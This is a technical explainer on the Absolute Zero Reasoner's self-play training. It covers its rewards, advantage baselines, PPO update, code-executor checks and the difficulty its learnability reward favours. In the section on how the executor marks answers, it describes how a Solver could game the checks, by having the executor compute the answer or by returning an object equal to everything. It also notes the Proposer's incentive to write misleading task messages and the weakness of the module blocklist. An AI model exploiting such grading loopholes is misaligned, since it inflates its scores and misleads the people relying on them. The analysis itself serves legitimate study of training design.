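$$R(y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{role}} & \text{if the response is acceptable,}\\ -0.5 & \text{if it is wrong but well formatted,}\\ -1 & \text{if it has a format error.}\end{cases}$$

The format is the tagged layout from R1, with separate tags for the reasoning and the answer. For the Solver, "acceptable" means correct, and $r_{\text{role}}$ is 1 for a correct answer. A correct answer in the right format therefore scores 1, a wrong answer in the right format scores −0.5, and any answer in the wrong format scores −1. The half-point difference between the last two matters at the start, when a base model seldom answers correctly and would otherwise get little guidance on how to lay out a response. Once the model follows the format reliably, its score depends only on whether the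 answer is correct.

The Proposer's reward for an acceptable task is one minus the solve rate, or 0 if the Solver always or never succeeds. With eight attempts the highest possible score is 0.875, for a task solved once. A proposal counts as well formatted only if it produces a valid task, so a program that crashes scores −1, the same as a response with no tags.

The formula alone doesn't settle the reward for a valid task that the Solver always or never solves. Such a task has an $r_{\text{role}}$ of 0, but it could also count as a well-formatted response that is "wrong", which would give it −0.5. The separate definition of the Proposer's reward points to 0, and Wingard's team used 0 when they rebuilt the method. If the reward is 0, a useless task like this scores closer to the best possible task than to an invalid one, and the Proposer mainly learns to write programs that run. If it is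 −0.5, the Proposer mainly learns to get the difficulty right.

If the score is 0, the Proposer would probably learn to write valid tasks before it learns to make them suitably difficult. Wingard and two teammates saw an extreme version of this in a project of about five days at ARENA, an AI safety training programme. They used a 3-billion-parameter model and replaced general Python programs with a single family of modular arithmetic problems. Accuracy on problems held back from training rose by about 10 percentage points over 200 epochs, but for most of that time the Proposer's average reward was negative because the model couldn't format its proposals. Around step 180 it learned to format them, and the reward rose to 0, which is what correctly formatted tasks would earn if they were too easy or too hard.

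Accuracy on the held-back problems fell at the same moment. Wingard suspects that learning to format proposals damaged the model's ability to format answers, which could happen when both roles share the same weights. But the Solver's practice material also changed then. While the proposals were malformed, the program had given the Solver problems prepared in advance, and it now switched to the model's own. One short run of a simplified system isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. It does show that prepared problems can hide a failing Proposer, since the Solver kept improving for about 180 steps in a "self-play" run that used almost none of the model's own tasks.

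### From scores to advantages

Before using the scores, the training program converts each one into an advantage. *Lecture 4* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning for language models, gives the simplest version, which only subtracts the batch's average reward from each score.

Without the subtraction, a response with a reward of 0.1 would become more probable even in a batch where everything else scored 0.9. Most methods also divide by the standard deviation, so that the size of the updates doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. For a response with reward $r$ in a comparison group $G$,

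$$A = \frac{r - \mu_G}{\sigma_G},$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

The methods differ in their choice of $G$. DeepSeek-AI's method for R1, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response with other responses to the same question. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares each response with the whole batch, across all questions. AZR divides the batch by task type and role and compares each response with the 64 in its division, so it compares deduction proposals only with other deduction proposals, for example. This method is called Task-Relative REINFORCE++ (TRR++).

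GRPO would not have worked with AZR's batches, because AZR samples only one response to each prompt. GRPO compares each response's reward with the mean reward of its group, and in a group of one the two are equal, so every advantage would be zero. To use GRPO, AZR would have needed several answers to each task in the batch and several proposals from each prompt that asks for a task.

The single baseline of REINFORCE++ could be used, but it would compare proposals with answers, which are rewarded on different scales. For example, in a small batch, four deduction proposals might score 0.875, 0.5, 0 and −1, while four deduction answers score 1, 1, 1 and −0.5. The proposals average 0.094, the answers average 0.625, and all eight together average 0.359.

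| Response | Reward | Advantage within its own group | Advantage in the pooled batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, solved 1 time in 8 | 0.875 | +1.11 | +0.71 |
| Proposal, solved 4 times in 8 | 0.5 | +0.58 | +0.19 |
| Proposal, always or never solved | 0 | −0.13 | −0.49 |
| Proposal, invalid | −1 | −1.55 | −1.87 |
| Answer, correct (three of these) | 1 | +0.58 | +0.88 |
| Answer, wrong | −0.5 | −1.73 | −1.18 |

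The proposal that the Solver gets right half the time is a good task, and its reward is well above its own group's average. It is barely above the pooled average, so an update using that baseline would hardly reinforce it. The pooled baseline also makes the advantages too low for all four proposals and too high for every answer, including the wrong one.

In this example, the unclear score for useless tasks determines whether training discourages the third proposal mildly or strongly. If the proposal scored −0.5 instead of 0, its advantage within its own group would drop from −0.13 to about −0.62.

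The gap between the two roles' average rewards changes as the model learns. Suppose all tasks are valid, all answers are well formatted, and every task has the same solve rate $s$, between 0 and 1. Answers then earn an average reward of $s - 0.5(1-s) = 1.5s - 0.5$, while proposals earn an average of $1 - s$. The two are equal only at $s = 0.6$. If the roles share a pooled baseline, proposals fall below it on average when the solve rate is higher than 0.6, and answers fall below it on average when the rate is lower. The same proposal could therefore score above or below the baseline depending on how well the Solver does on unrelated tasks. Separate baselines for the two roles remove this problem.

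Dividing by a separate standard deviation also gives all six groups advantages of the same average size. AZR's list of settings has no value for $\lambda$, the weight on solving in the general objective. TRR++ makes one almost unnecessary, because 64 normalised proposals and 64 normalised answers of each type carry about equal weight.

The division can also exaggerate the effect of a rare result. If 63 of 64 deduction answers are correct and one is wrong, the correct ones each get an advantage of about +0.13 and the wrong one gets −7.9. The wrong answer then counts as much as all the correct ones combined. That may be reasonable if the error reflects a real weakness, but less so if the model just sampled an unlucky token.

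TRR++ also loses the extra credit that GRPO gives for correct answers to hard questions. With eight answers to a question, GRPO gives a correct answer an advantage of about +2.6 if it was the only correct one, and about +0.4 if seven of the eight were correct. TRR++ compares answers to 64 different questions, so a correct answer to the hardest question gets the same advantage as a correct answer to the easiest.

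For the same reason, a correct answer gets a positive advantage even on a task that the Solver always solves, so the task still affects AZR's update, whereas in GRPO it would not. Over many samples these effects cancel out, because making one correct answer more probable makes other, equally correct answers less probable, so the task doesn't improve the Solver on average. In any single round, though, they add noise that makes the update slightly less accurate, which is another reason to discourage the Proposer from setting such tasks.

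### Does the choice of baseline matter?

Hu and colleagues argue that GRPO's small groups are a flaw because the mean and standard deviation of four or eight rewards are poor estimates. They prove that dividing by the standard deviation of such a small group biases the advantage, and they warn that the advantage can become very large when all the rewards in a group are nearly equal. The warning applies mainly to graded rewards, such as scores from a neural network. If eight answers can only score 0 or 1, the standard deviation is either zero, in which case the group produces no update, or at least 0.33.

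The most dramatic experiment used only 30 training questions, from the 2024 AIME exam. The model trained with GRPO memorised them, scoring 95% on those questions and 0% on the 2025 exam. The model trained with REINFORCE++ scored 71% and 2.5%. With 16 tries at each 2025 problem, the scores were 0.4% for GRPO and 40% for REINFORCE++.

The gap nearly closes with a training set of ordinary size. Hu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-Math base model in the zero setting on the MATH dataset. REINFORCE++ scored 21.0% on AIME 2024 and 72% on MATH-500, while GRPO scored 19.0% and 73%. AZR's developers expect overfitting to be less likely than with a fixed dataset because AZR's questions change every round. The result with 30 questions is therefore weak evidence about AZR, and the result with MATH suggests that a batch-wide baseline is a sensible choice but not a decisive one.

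AZR trains on one answer per question. In a REINFORCE++ experiment on general chat, one answer per question did as well as GRPO with four, scoring 46.7 against 46.8. But AZR trains on reasoning tasks, and for complex reasoning Hu and colleagues recommend a different version, which takes several answers to each question and subtracts their mean reward before normalising over the batch.

None of these experiments involves one model in two roles, the situation TRR++ is designed for. The case for separate baselines in AZR rests on arithmetic like that in the table above. It is a convincing argument that a pooled baseline would distort the Proposer's training, but *Absolute Zero* doesn't include a pooled baseline in its ablations, so the size of the benefit of separate baselines is unknown.

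### Changing the weights

The update uses the objective from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\Big(s_t(\theta)\,A,\ \operatorname{clip}\big(s_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\big)\,A\Big)\right].$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $A$ is the response's advantage, which is the same for every token. The ratio $s_t$ is the probability the updated model gives token $t$, divided by the probability the model gave it when it wrote the response. Full PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. REINFORCE++ and TRR++ use averages instead of a critic, which saves a lot of memory.

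Clipping limits how much the objective rewards changing a token's probability. Suppose a token in a good response had a probability of 10%, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a common choice. Raising the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 12%. For a token in a bad response that also started at 10%, lowering the probability helps only until it reaches 8%. This matters when several update steps use the same responses, because each step moves the model further from the one that generated them, and the advantages become less relevant.

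In AZR, the clipping may never take effect. The settings allow one pass over each batch. A copy of the released code, which the user hjkim00 uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, sets the number of responses per step to the batch size times the number of task types times two roles. With the published settings, that is 384, or every response in the round. The program therefore takes one step per round, and when it computes that step, the model is still identical to the one that wrote the responses, so every ratio equals 1 and falls within the limits. The copy belongs to a later project and may differ from the original, but if the original works the same way, AZR in effect uses six baselines with plain REINFORCE, the decades-old method of weighting each response by its advantage.

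The factor $1/|y|$ spreads a response's advantage over its tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 200. If the code follows the formula, this weaker penalty could contribute to the growth in response length, alongside the trial and error that the paper gives as a cause.

AZR omits the KL penalty that many systems use. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To apply it, the training program keeps a frozen copy of the initial model and reduces the reward when the trained model gives its own response a much higher probability than the frozen copy does. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the penalty is meant to keep the trained model from drifting too far from the initial one. The basic version of REINFORCE++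 includes it in the reward.

Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the base model saves the memory and computation that a second model would need, and lets training change the model as far as the rewards take it. The case for leaving it out is stronger in AZR than in systems where a neural network awards the score. In those systems, the penalty also helps to stop the model from drifting into odd text that the network scores highly, and a Python interpreter is harder to exploit in this way. But the penalty also protects abilities and habits that the reward doesn't measure, and AZR has no substitute for that protection. For example, the reasoning before an answer can change language or style without affecting the reward.

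The small learning rate, fixed at $10^{-6}$, limits how far training can move the weights. AdamW, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. As a rough estimate, 500 steps could shift a single weight by around 0.0005. The model's behaviour changes through billions of these small, coordinated shifts.

Two further settings encourage the model to vary its output. It samples each token according to its own unaltered probabilities, instead of favouring the likeliest, and it gets a small bonus, with a weight of 0.001, for keeping those probabilities spread out. The researchers used the same settings for every model, which makes the runs easier to compare. However, settings that suit a 7-billion-parameter model may not be the best for one with 3 or 14 billion.

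After the step, the Proposer and the Solver both use the same new weights. The Proposer draws six more examples from buffers that now include the last round's tasks. The Solver then attempts the new proposals, and it differs slightly from the Solver that determined the Proposer's last rewards.

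## How does running the code check tasks and answers?

In each round, the code executor runs the Proposer's program to check whether the task is valid and determine the correct answer before the Solver receives the task. After the Solver responds, the executor grades the response.

Python works out the output by running the program, so the Proposer never has to supply an answer. Even if the Proposer misunderstands its own program, as it did with the "matrix reconstruction" task, the stored output will still be what the program returns. The Proposer can therefore set tasks that it couldn't reliably solve itself. It needs to do this because the tasks should be hard for the Solver, which has the same weights.

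### Three tests for a valid task

A proposed deduction or abduction task has to pass three tests. The program must run on the proposed input and return something, avoid certain Python modules, and give the same output when run twice.

The trial run catches ordinary mistakes. If the Proposer gives the product-finding program a list but no target, Python raises an error and the proposal fails. A function that never returns a value fails too.

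The list of forbidden modules in *Absolute Zero* has 15 entries, which seem to be banned for different reasons. Programs that use `random`, `time` or `datetime` can give a different result on each run. `subprocess` and `multiprocessing` start other programs on the machine. `hashlib` and `bcrypt` compute cryptographic hashes, which are designed to be practically impossible to reverse, so the model would have almost no chance of solving an abduction task built on one.

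The list is a weak security measure. It has no entry for `open`, the Python command that reads and writes files, or for the `os` module as a whole, which can delete them. The Proposer's prompt forbids file access, but the model could still write code that accesses files. The paper also describes the trial run before the module check. If the software follows that order, a harmful program runs before the check rejects it.

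The developer of *nondet*, a small tool that runs Python functions repeatedly to see whether their results change, ran into this problem on a real codebase. One function raised a type error on its first run and a "file exists" error on its second, because the tool's own test had created a file. The AZR team recommends running the code on a separate service such as E2B for better safety.

In the paper's text, each of the ten inputs for an induction task goes through all three tests, but Algorithm 1 lists only the trial run. The difference probably matters little, since the program has already passed the other two tests on its original input.

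### Why AZR excludes random programs

The researchers' Sudoku puzzle shows the problem with programs that make random choices. Its program blanks out 51 of the grid's 81 cells at random. To mark an answer, the executor would run the program on the Solver's grid and compare the result with the stored puzzle. There are about $10^{22}$ ways to choose the 51 cells, so even the correct grid would almost certainly fail. The puzzle works as a demonstration because a person can check the grid, but AZR's own tests would have rejected it.

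Random programs would also distort the Proposer's reward. Suppose a program flips a coin and the executor stores "heads". The Solver can only guess, so it is right about half the time. The Proposer then receives a reward of about 0.5, as it would for a task of suitable difficulty, even though the Solver learns nothing. The researchers excluded random programs to keep the marking simple, and they hope to include them in later versions.

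A deterministic program $p$ satisfies

$$p(i)^{(1)} = p(i)^{(2)} = p(i)^{(3)} = \cdots$$

for every input $i$, where the superscripts number independent runs. The executor can't try every input or keep running forever, so it tries the proposed input twice. If a program returns its possible values with probabilities $q_1, q_2, \ldots$, two independent runs agree with probability $\sum_k q_k^2$. A program that returns one value 90% of the time and another 10% of the time therefore passes with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. With ten runs it would still pass 35% of the time, and getting below 5% would take 29 runs. The researchers chose two to save computation.

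Such a program does less damage than one might expect from the 82% figure. In about 99% of the cases where it passes, the stored output is the common value, so a Solver that predicts the common value is marked correct. Abduction tasks are affected more, because the executor reruns the program to mark the answer and would reject a correct input about one time in ten. The module list also blocks the most obvious ways of writing such a program.

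### What both runs can miss

The module list and the second run can both miss randomness from Python sets, which are collections with no fixed order. The order in which Python goes through a set depends partly on the elements' hashes, which are numbers computed from their contents. According to the technology site LWN, Python mixes a random seed into the hashes of strings when the interpreter starts, to defend against attackers who flood web servers with strings that share a hash. According to older Python documentation, the resulting hashes stay constant within a process but not from one process to the next.

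The command `list({'alpha', 'beta', 'gamma'})` can therefore order the words differently each time Python starts, but it normally keeps the same order within one session. The checking code printed in *Absolute Zero* makes both calls inside a single `exec` command, so they share one process and one seed. A program that removes duplicate words with `list(set(words))` would pass the test even though its output can change when Python restarts.

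Three different words have six possible orders, and the Solver cannot know which one the executor stored. If it guessed evenly among the six, it would be right one time in six, and the Proposer would earn about 0.60 on average, more than it earns for a task the Solver gets right half the time. A real model's guesses would cluster around a few orders, such as the order of the words in the input, so the Proposer's actual average could be well below 0.60.

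The problem also affects only certain programs. Python doesn't apply the random seed to integers, which most of the paper's printed examples use. A program that returns the set itself also avoids the problem, because Python treats two sets with the same elements as equal. Making the second call in a new process would catch many of the remaining cases. *nondet* compares results from three processes. According to its documentation, this misses the problem an estimated 2.8% of the time for a collection of three strings.

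Sharing a process can also corrupt the stored answer. Consider this program, which keeps a list outside its main function:

```python
seen = []
def f(x):
    seen.append(x)
    return seen
```

A single call to `f(7)` returns `[7]`. The check calls `f(7)` twice and compares the results, but both calls return the same list, which holds `[7, 7]` after the second call, so the check finds no difference. The last line of the check then produces `[7, 7]` as the output. If the executor stores that value, a Solver that traces the program correctly will always be marked wrong. The Proposer gets no reward for a task the Solver always fails, so training shouldn't encourage such programs, but running the code can still occasionally produce a wrong answer key.

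### How the executor marks an answer

Each task type has its own comparison. In simplified form:

```python
stored_output == answer                              # deduction
stored_output == f(answer)                           # abduction
all(output == answer(input) for input, output in pairs)   # induction
```

For deduction, the executor compares values rather than text, so spacing doesn't matter, the elements of a set can come in any order, and `1/2` matches `0.5`. But the values must match exactly. For a triangle with sides 2, 3 and 4, Python returns the area, about 2.9047375, to roughly sixteen digits, so a Solver that applies Heron's formula correctly but rounds the result gets no credit.

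For abduction, the executor never compares the Solver's input with the Proposer's. If the Solver answers the product-finding task with `[2, 5], 10` instead of the original list and target, the executor evaluates

```python
[(2, 5)] == f([2, 5], 10)
```

which is true. The answer `[5, 2], 10` would fail, because the program would then return `[(5, 2)]`. Many programs turn several inputs into the same output, so a comparison with the original input would punish good answers.

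For induction, the Solver's program earns credit only if it matches all ten outputs, visible and hidden.

A Solver could also cheat the printed checks, because the executor evaluates the Solver's answer as Python code. The deduction check loads the original program first, so the Solver could answer `f([2, 3, 5, 7, 10], 10)` and have the executor compute the output. In an induction task, the Solver could write a program that returns a custom object defined to equal everything, which would match all ten outputs. The paper doesn't report either trick, and the full software may block them. If it doesn't, training would reinforce a trick once the model happened to use it.

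### What a correct mark proves

Apart from tricks and rare faults in the answer key, a correct mark in deduction means the Solver's output is what the program returns, and a correct mark in abduction means its input produces the required output. Induction gives a weaker guarantee, because two programs that agree on ten inputs may differ on others.

A task can pass every validity test without being worth solving. The identity function passes them all, and so does a program with twenty pointless steps. AZR uses the Proposer's reward to choose between valid tasks.

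A correct mark also doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. The Llama-based model got the right answer about "cookie" and "code" from a trace that contained an invented value. Because every token in a response gets the same advantage, training reinforces the invented value along with the answer. Over many tasks, sound reasoning should succeed more often and so be reinforced more, but this works poorly for tasks with only two plausible answers.

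Nothing checks the message in an induction task. If a program adds up the odd numbers in a list and the message describes adding up the even ones, the task is still valid. Attempts that follow the message will fail, which lowers the solve rate. This raises the Proposer's reward as long as some attempts succeed, as they may if the Solver relies on the examples instead. The Proposer therefore has a mild incentive to write misleading messages. *Absolute Zero* doesn't measure the messages' accuracy, so how often the Proposer does this is unknown.

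### Comments and variables that give the answer away

Execution also can't detect a task that contains its own answer. In an abduction task, which asks the Solver for a program's input, the Proposer might, for example, leave the line `test_input = [2, 3, 5, 7, 10]` above the function. The Solver sees the whole program, so it could copy the list. The researchers found that leaks through global variables (those defined outside the main function) were especially common in abduction tasks.

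Removing these variables lowered performance on the self-set tasks, but this is weaker evidence for keeping the leaks than it seems. Tasks without leaks are harder, so scores should fall even if the model learns just as much. A comparison on outside benchmarks would show whether the leaks help the model learn, but the paper gives no figures for that comparison.

The researchers suggest that rewarding the altered program misled the Proposer. This is plausible, and the effect could be quite large. If the function uses a global variable, deleting that variable makes the program crash, and the Proposer then scores −1 for a program that originally worked. The paper doesn't explain how the clean-up treated variables that were in use, so it's unclear whether this happened.

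They compare their other explanation, that the Solver learns from reasoning towards a visible answer, to STaR, a 2022 training method. When a model gets a question wrong, STaR shows it the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads there. The comparison is loose because STaR removes the answer from the question before training on the reasoning, so the model learns to produce the reasoning without seeing the answer. AZR leaves the answer in, and a Solver that copies it gets the same reward as one that works it out.

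The Proposer's reward is a better safeguard. If the Solver spots a leak every time, the solve rate is 1 and the Proposer gets no reward, so a task with a leak can earn a reward only if the Solver sometimes misses the leak.

The paper doesn't specify which tasks suffered when the researchers removed comments. They explained the performance drop by saying that hints in the comments make some impossible tasks solvable. Deduction tasks are always solvable in principle without comments, because comments don't affect what the program returns and the Solver can trace the code. But they can still be too hard for a 7-billion-parameter model. If a hint raises the Solver from no correct attempts in eight to two, the Proposer's reward rises from 0 to 0.75 and the Solver has some correct answers to learn from.

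If this explanation is right, removing comments should hurt deduction and abduction more than induction, because induction tasks already have a message that can carry hints. The paper doesn't report the drop separately for each task type.

Another explanation fits equally well. The researchers noticed that the Proposer sometimes wrote plans in comments between pieces of code. The clean-up removed comments before the programs entered the buffers, so later prompts showed the Proposer only uncommented examples. It may therefore have stopped planning in comments and written worse programs. Hiding comments from the Solver while keeping them in the buffers would distinguish the two explanations, but the team doesn't report trying this.

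### What happens without an outside check

Some methods train a model on its own answers without any outside check. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced in 2025, takes questions without answers and treats the model's most common answer as correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests a version in which the model answers each question 16 times. Responses that match the most common answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

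Rewarding the majority answer works when the model is usually right. But suppose it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. The wrong answer will usually win the vote, so training makes it more common and more likely to win the next vote. In a deduction task with the same probabilities, AZR would check each answer by running the code and reward only the correct one.

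*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this result. Under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 as training continues, whether or not that answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. AZR's Proposer gets the highest reward for tasks that the Solver usually fails, so a majority vote would be a particularly bad way to check the answers.

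The experiments in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also tested self-certainty, a reward based on the model's confidence in its own response. Under prolonged training, every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had problems with the majority-vote and self-certainty rewards. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on science questions, the majority-vote reward rose sharply while performance declined, and self-certainty made training collapse completely. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been specialised for mathematics, stayed stable on mathematics questions with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty.

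These models are small, so the results don't rule out that majority voting works where a model is already strong. But it is hard to know in advance when it will work. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), posted in November, notes that the field still lacks a formal account of when a model's own labels are reliable.

The Solver can't raise its reward just by agreeing with itself, because repeating a wrong answer doesn't make the executor mark it correct. The remaining danger is that the Proposer could learn to write programs whose stored answers depend partly on chance, such as the order of a set of strings. Developers can fix that fault by starting a new process, but they can't correct a majority vote this way because it has no independent answer to compare with.

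This advantage applies only when a program can compute the answer. Most science questions have no such program, so researchers keep trying to make voting work. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes a compromise that gives verified answers more weight in the vote, which changes the winning answer on some questions.

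## How does the reward keep the tasks learnable?

The Proposer's reward has to keep valid tasks from being too easy or too hard, even as the Solver improves.

### Why a task needs both successes and failures

Let $p$ be the Solver's true solve rate on a task, the probability that any one attempt is correct. Training nudges the parameters in the direction that raises $p$ fastest, which mathematicians call the gradient of $p$. When an answer can only be right or wrong, the gradient is

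$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\big(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where $g_{\text{right}}$ is the average direction that makes a correct response more probable, and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same for an incorrect response. The formula follows from two facts. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the directions for all possible responses cancel out when weighted by probability, which gives $p\,g_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,g_{\text{wrong}} = 0$. And $p$ is the total probability of the correct responses, so its gradient is $p\,g_{\text{right}}$. Combining the two gives the product above.

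Training works by contrasting right answers with wrong ones, so a task that produces only one kind offers no contrast. The factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the Solver's success rate, is 0.25 when the Solver succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds one time in ten, and about 0.01 when it succeeds one time in a hundred.

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove in *LILO* that most existing reinforcement learning methods fail to learn from questions the model always or never gets right. *Frontier Learning* maintains a supply of useful questions by searching over the settings of hand-built problem generators, whereas AZR trains the model to write the questions itself.

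In AZR, tasks that the Solver never solves also add noise to the updates, just as tasks that it always solves do.

### Which difficulty earns the most?

Write $s$ for the solve rate measured in eight attempts. The Proposer's reward, called the learnability reward, is $1-s$, or 0 at either extreme:

| Correct attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

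A task earns the largest reward when the Solver solves it once in eight attempts, and no reward when the Solver never solves it. *Absolute Zero* describes the reward as favouring tasks of "moderate difficulty". This seems to conflict with the reward itself, because one success in eight is the lowest success rate above zero that eight attempts can give.

The conflict mostly disappears once we account for luck. The Proposer can choose a task but can't control how the eight attempts turn out. If a task has a true solve rate of one in eight, the Solver will fail all eight attempts 34% of the time, leaving the Proposer with nothing, so the task earns only 0.53 on average.

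The same reasoning works for any $p$. The average of $1-s$ is $1-p$, but this average credits the Proposer with a full point whenever all eight attempts fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^8$. The true reward in that case is 0, so

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = (1-p) - (1-p)^8.$$

Eight successes need no correction, since $1-s$ is already 0 in that case. The average reward is greatest where its derivative is zero, which happens when $8(1-p)^7 = 1$. This gives $p = 1 - 8^{-1/7} \approx 0.26$ and an average reward of about 0.65.

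AZR gives the highest average reward to tasks that the Solver gets right about one time in four, which are hard but solvable. The reward falls faster below this solve rate than above it, so a task solved 11% of the time earns about 0.50, the same as one solved 50% of the time. At a 90% solve rate, the average reward is 0.10.

AZR's scoring formula is unclear on the score for a valid task that the Solver always or never solves, but this makes little difference here. If such a task scores −0.5 instead of 0, the peak in expected reward moves from a solve rate of 26% to about 30%.

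The number of attempts matters much more. With $n$ attempts in place of eight, the peak lies at

$$p = 1 - n^{-1/(n-1)}.$$

| Attempts per task | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate with the highest average reward | 50% | 37% | 26% | 17% | 6% |
| Average reward at that solve rate | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The more often the Solver tries a very hard task, the less likely it is to fail every time, so the Proposer risks less by setting such tasks. The list of training settings in *Absolute Zero* presents the number of attempts as a way to estimate accuracy, but that number also determines how hard the tasks should be to earn the most reward. With 64 attempts, the researchers would measure difficulty much more precisely but get a worse curriculum, because the reward would favor tasks with a solve rate of about 6%, where the factor $p(1-p)$ is less than a third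 of its value at 26%.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adapts the reward for a model that plants bugs in real software and then repairs them. A valid bug scores $-\alpha$ if the model always or never fixes it, and $1-(1+\alpha)s$ otherwise, where $s$ is the solve rate and $\alpha$ is set to 0.8. This is AZR's reward multiplied by $1+\alpha$ and then lowered by $\alpha$, so with the same number of attempts it peaks at the same solve rate.

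The reward that Wei and colleagues use differs from AZR's mainly in how valid bugs compare with invalid ones, which score −1. With eight attempts, a valid but useless bug scores only 0.2 more than an invalid one, and the best possible bug scores 1.575 more than the useless one. In AZR, if useless tasks score 0, the corresponding gaps are 1 and 0.875. Wei and colleagues' version thus puts much more pressure on the model to get the difficulty right, and much less on merely producing something that runs.

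### Would it be better to aim for one half?

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at a solve rate of 50%, and several other systems target that rate. The factor comes from research on agents in games and simulators, where a "teacher" program chooses levels for a "student". Tzannetos and colleagues proposed it in 2023, according to *Kinetix* (2024), a paper on agents trained on physics-based control tasks.

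*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined methods meant to choose levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the student's result and the best possible one. The estimates these methods used tracked the student's success rate instead, so students spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues then trained students directly on levels with a high $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the student's success rate. This often worked better than choosing levels by two standard estimates of regret, according to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), which adopts the same score.

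AZR's reward is closely related to this score. With two attempts, the Proposer receives a reward of 0.5 if exactly one succeeds and nothing otherwise. The probability of exactly one success is $2p(1-p)$, so the average reward is $p(1-p)$. Each further attempt moves the peak of AZR's average reward towards harder tasks, but the peak of $s(1-s)$ stays at one half however many attempts are used to measure $s$. Developers who wanted more precision without harder tasks could therefore use $s(1-s)$ instead.

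Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a tent-shaped reward in a system that writes its own mathematics problems:

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|.$$

R-Zero's reward is 1 when $\hat p$ is one half and falls linearly to 0 as $\hat p$ approaches 0 or 1. R-Zero has no code executor, so $\hat p$ is the share of ten answers that agree with the most common answer. Problems with 20% and 80% agreement both earn 0.4, whereas AZR would give a problem with a 20% solve rate four times the reward of one with an 80% solve rate, if it measured those rates exactly.

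R-Zero has another reason to avoid problems with low solve rates. When the answers rarely agree, the problem may be ambiguous or the majority answer may be wrong. AZR gets its answers from running the code, so a low solve rate doesn't suggest that those answers are wrong. The Proposer can therefore aim for harder tasks without making the training data less accurate.

Huang and colleagues justify their choice with a result from earlier work on how far the current Solver is from the best possible one. They take this distance, a KL divergence, as a measure of learning potential, and give a lower bound for it that is proportional to $p(1-p)$. The bound involves a temperature $\beta$, which controls how strongly training restrains the model from changing. When $\beta$ is large, $p(1-p)$ does track the distance closely. But if the best Solver is the one that maximises its reward minus $\beta$ times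 its divergence from the current one, the exact distance is

$$\log\!\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big) - \frac{p}{\beta},$$

which peaks at a solve rate of about 42% for $\beta = 1$ and 10% for $\beta = 0.1$. So the argument supports one half only under strong restraint, and AZR omits the penalty that would provide it. The distance is also an odd measure of how much a single step of training will teach, since a Solver can be far from the best one and still approach it slowly.

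The gradient formula is a better argument for a solve rate of one half, but it doesn't favour that rate by much, since $p(1-p)$ is still about three quarters of its maximum at 26%. Aiming lower may also help, because tasks the Solver solves a quarter of the time become more useful at first as it improves at them, while tasks it already solves half the time become less useful straight away.

Chae and colleagues tested this by putting the tent-shaped reward into AZR, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. That difference is too small to show that 26% is the better target, but it suggests that AZR is not very sensitive to the exact target. Chae and colleagues conclude that R-Zero's gains must come mainly from other parts of the system.

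### Difficulty is only a stand-in for progress

In the general Absolute Zero objective, the Proposer's reward represents how much training on a task is expected to improve the model. AZR instead measures how hard the task is for the current model, on the assumption that training on tasks of suitable difficulty will lead to improvement.

In the gradient formula, the solve rate determines $p(1-p)$ but not $g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}}$, the contrast between right and wrong answers. The model can therefore learn very different things from two tasks with the same solve rate.

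Suppose a program scrambles a number through thousands of steps and returns the remainder after division by 4. The program is deterministic and passes every validity check, but the Solver can't trace it within its token limit. It therefore guesses among 0, 1, 2 and 3 and is right about a quarter of the time. The Proposer earns 0.65 on average, almost exactly the highest average reward available. But the Solver reached its right and wrong answers in the same way, by guessing, so it learns at most the answer to this particular question.

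Tedious arithmetic is a milder case. If the Solver gets each addition right 99% of the time, a chain of 135 additions has a solve rate of about 26%. Training on such chains may make the Solver more careful. But once its accuracy reaches 99.5%, the Proposer can restore that solve rate by doubling the chain to about 270 additions, without setting a new kind of problem. The limit on response length would eventually stop the chains from growing.

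The reward can also be too low for useful tasks. An easy exercise might teach the Solver a trick that it needs for many harder ones, yet the Proposer gets only 0.125 if the Solver succeeds seven times out of eight. AZR calculates each reward from the attempts at that task alone, so the Proposer gets no credit for a task that helps the Solver with others.

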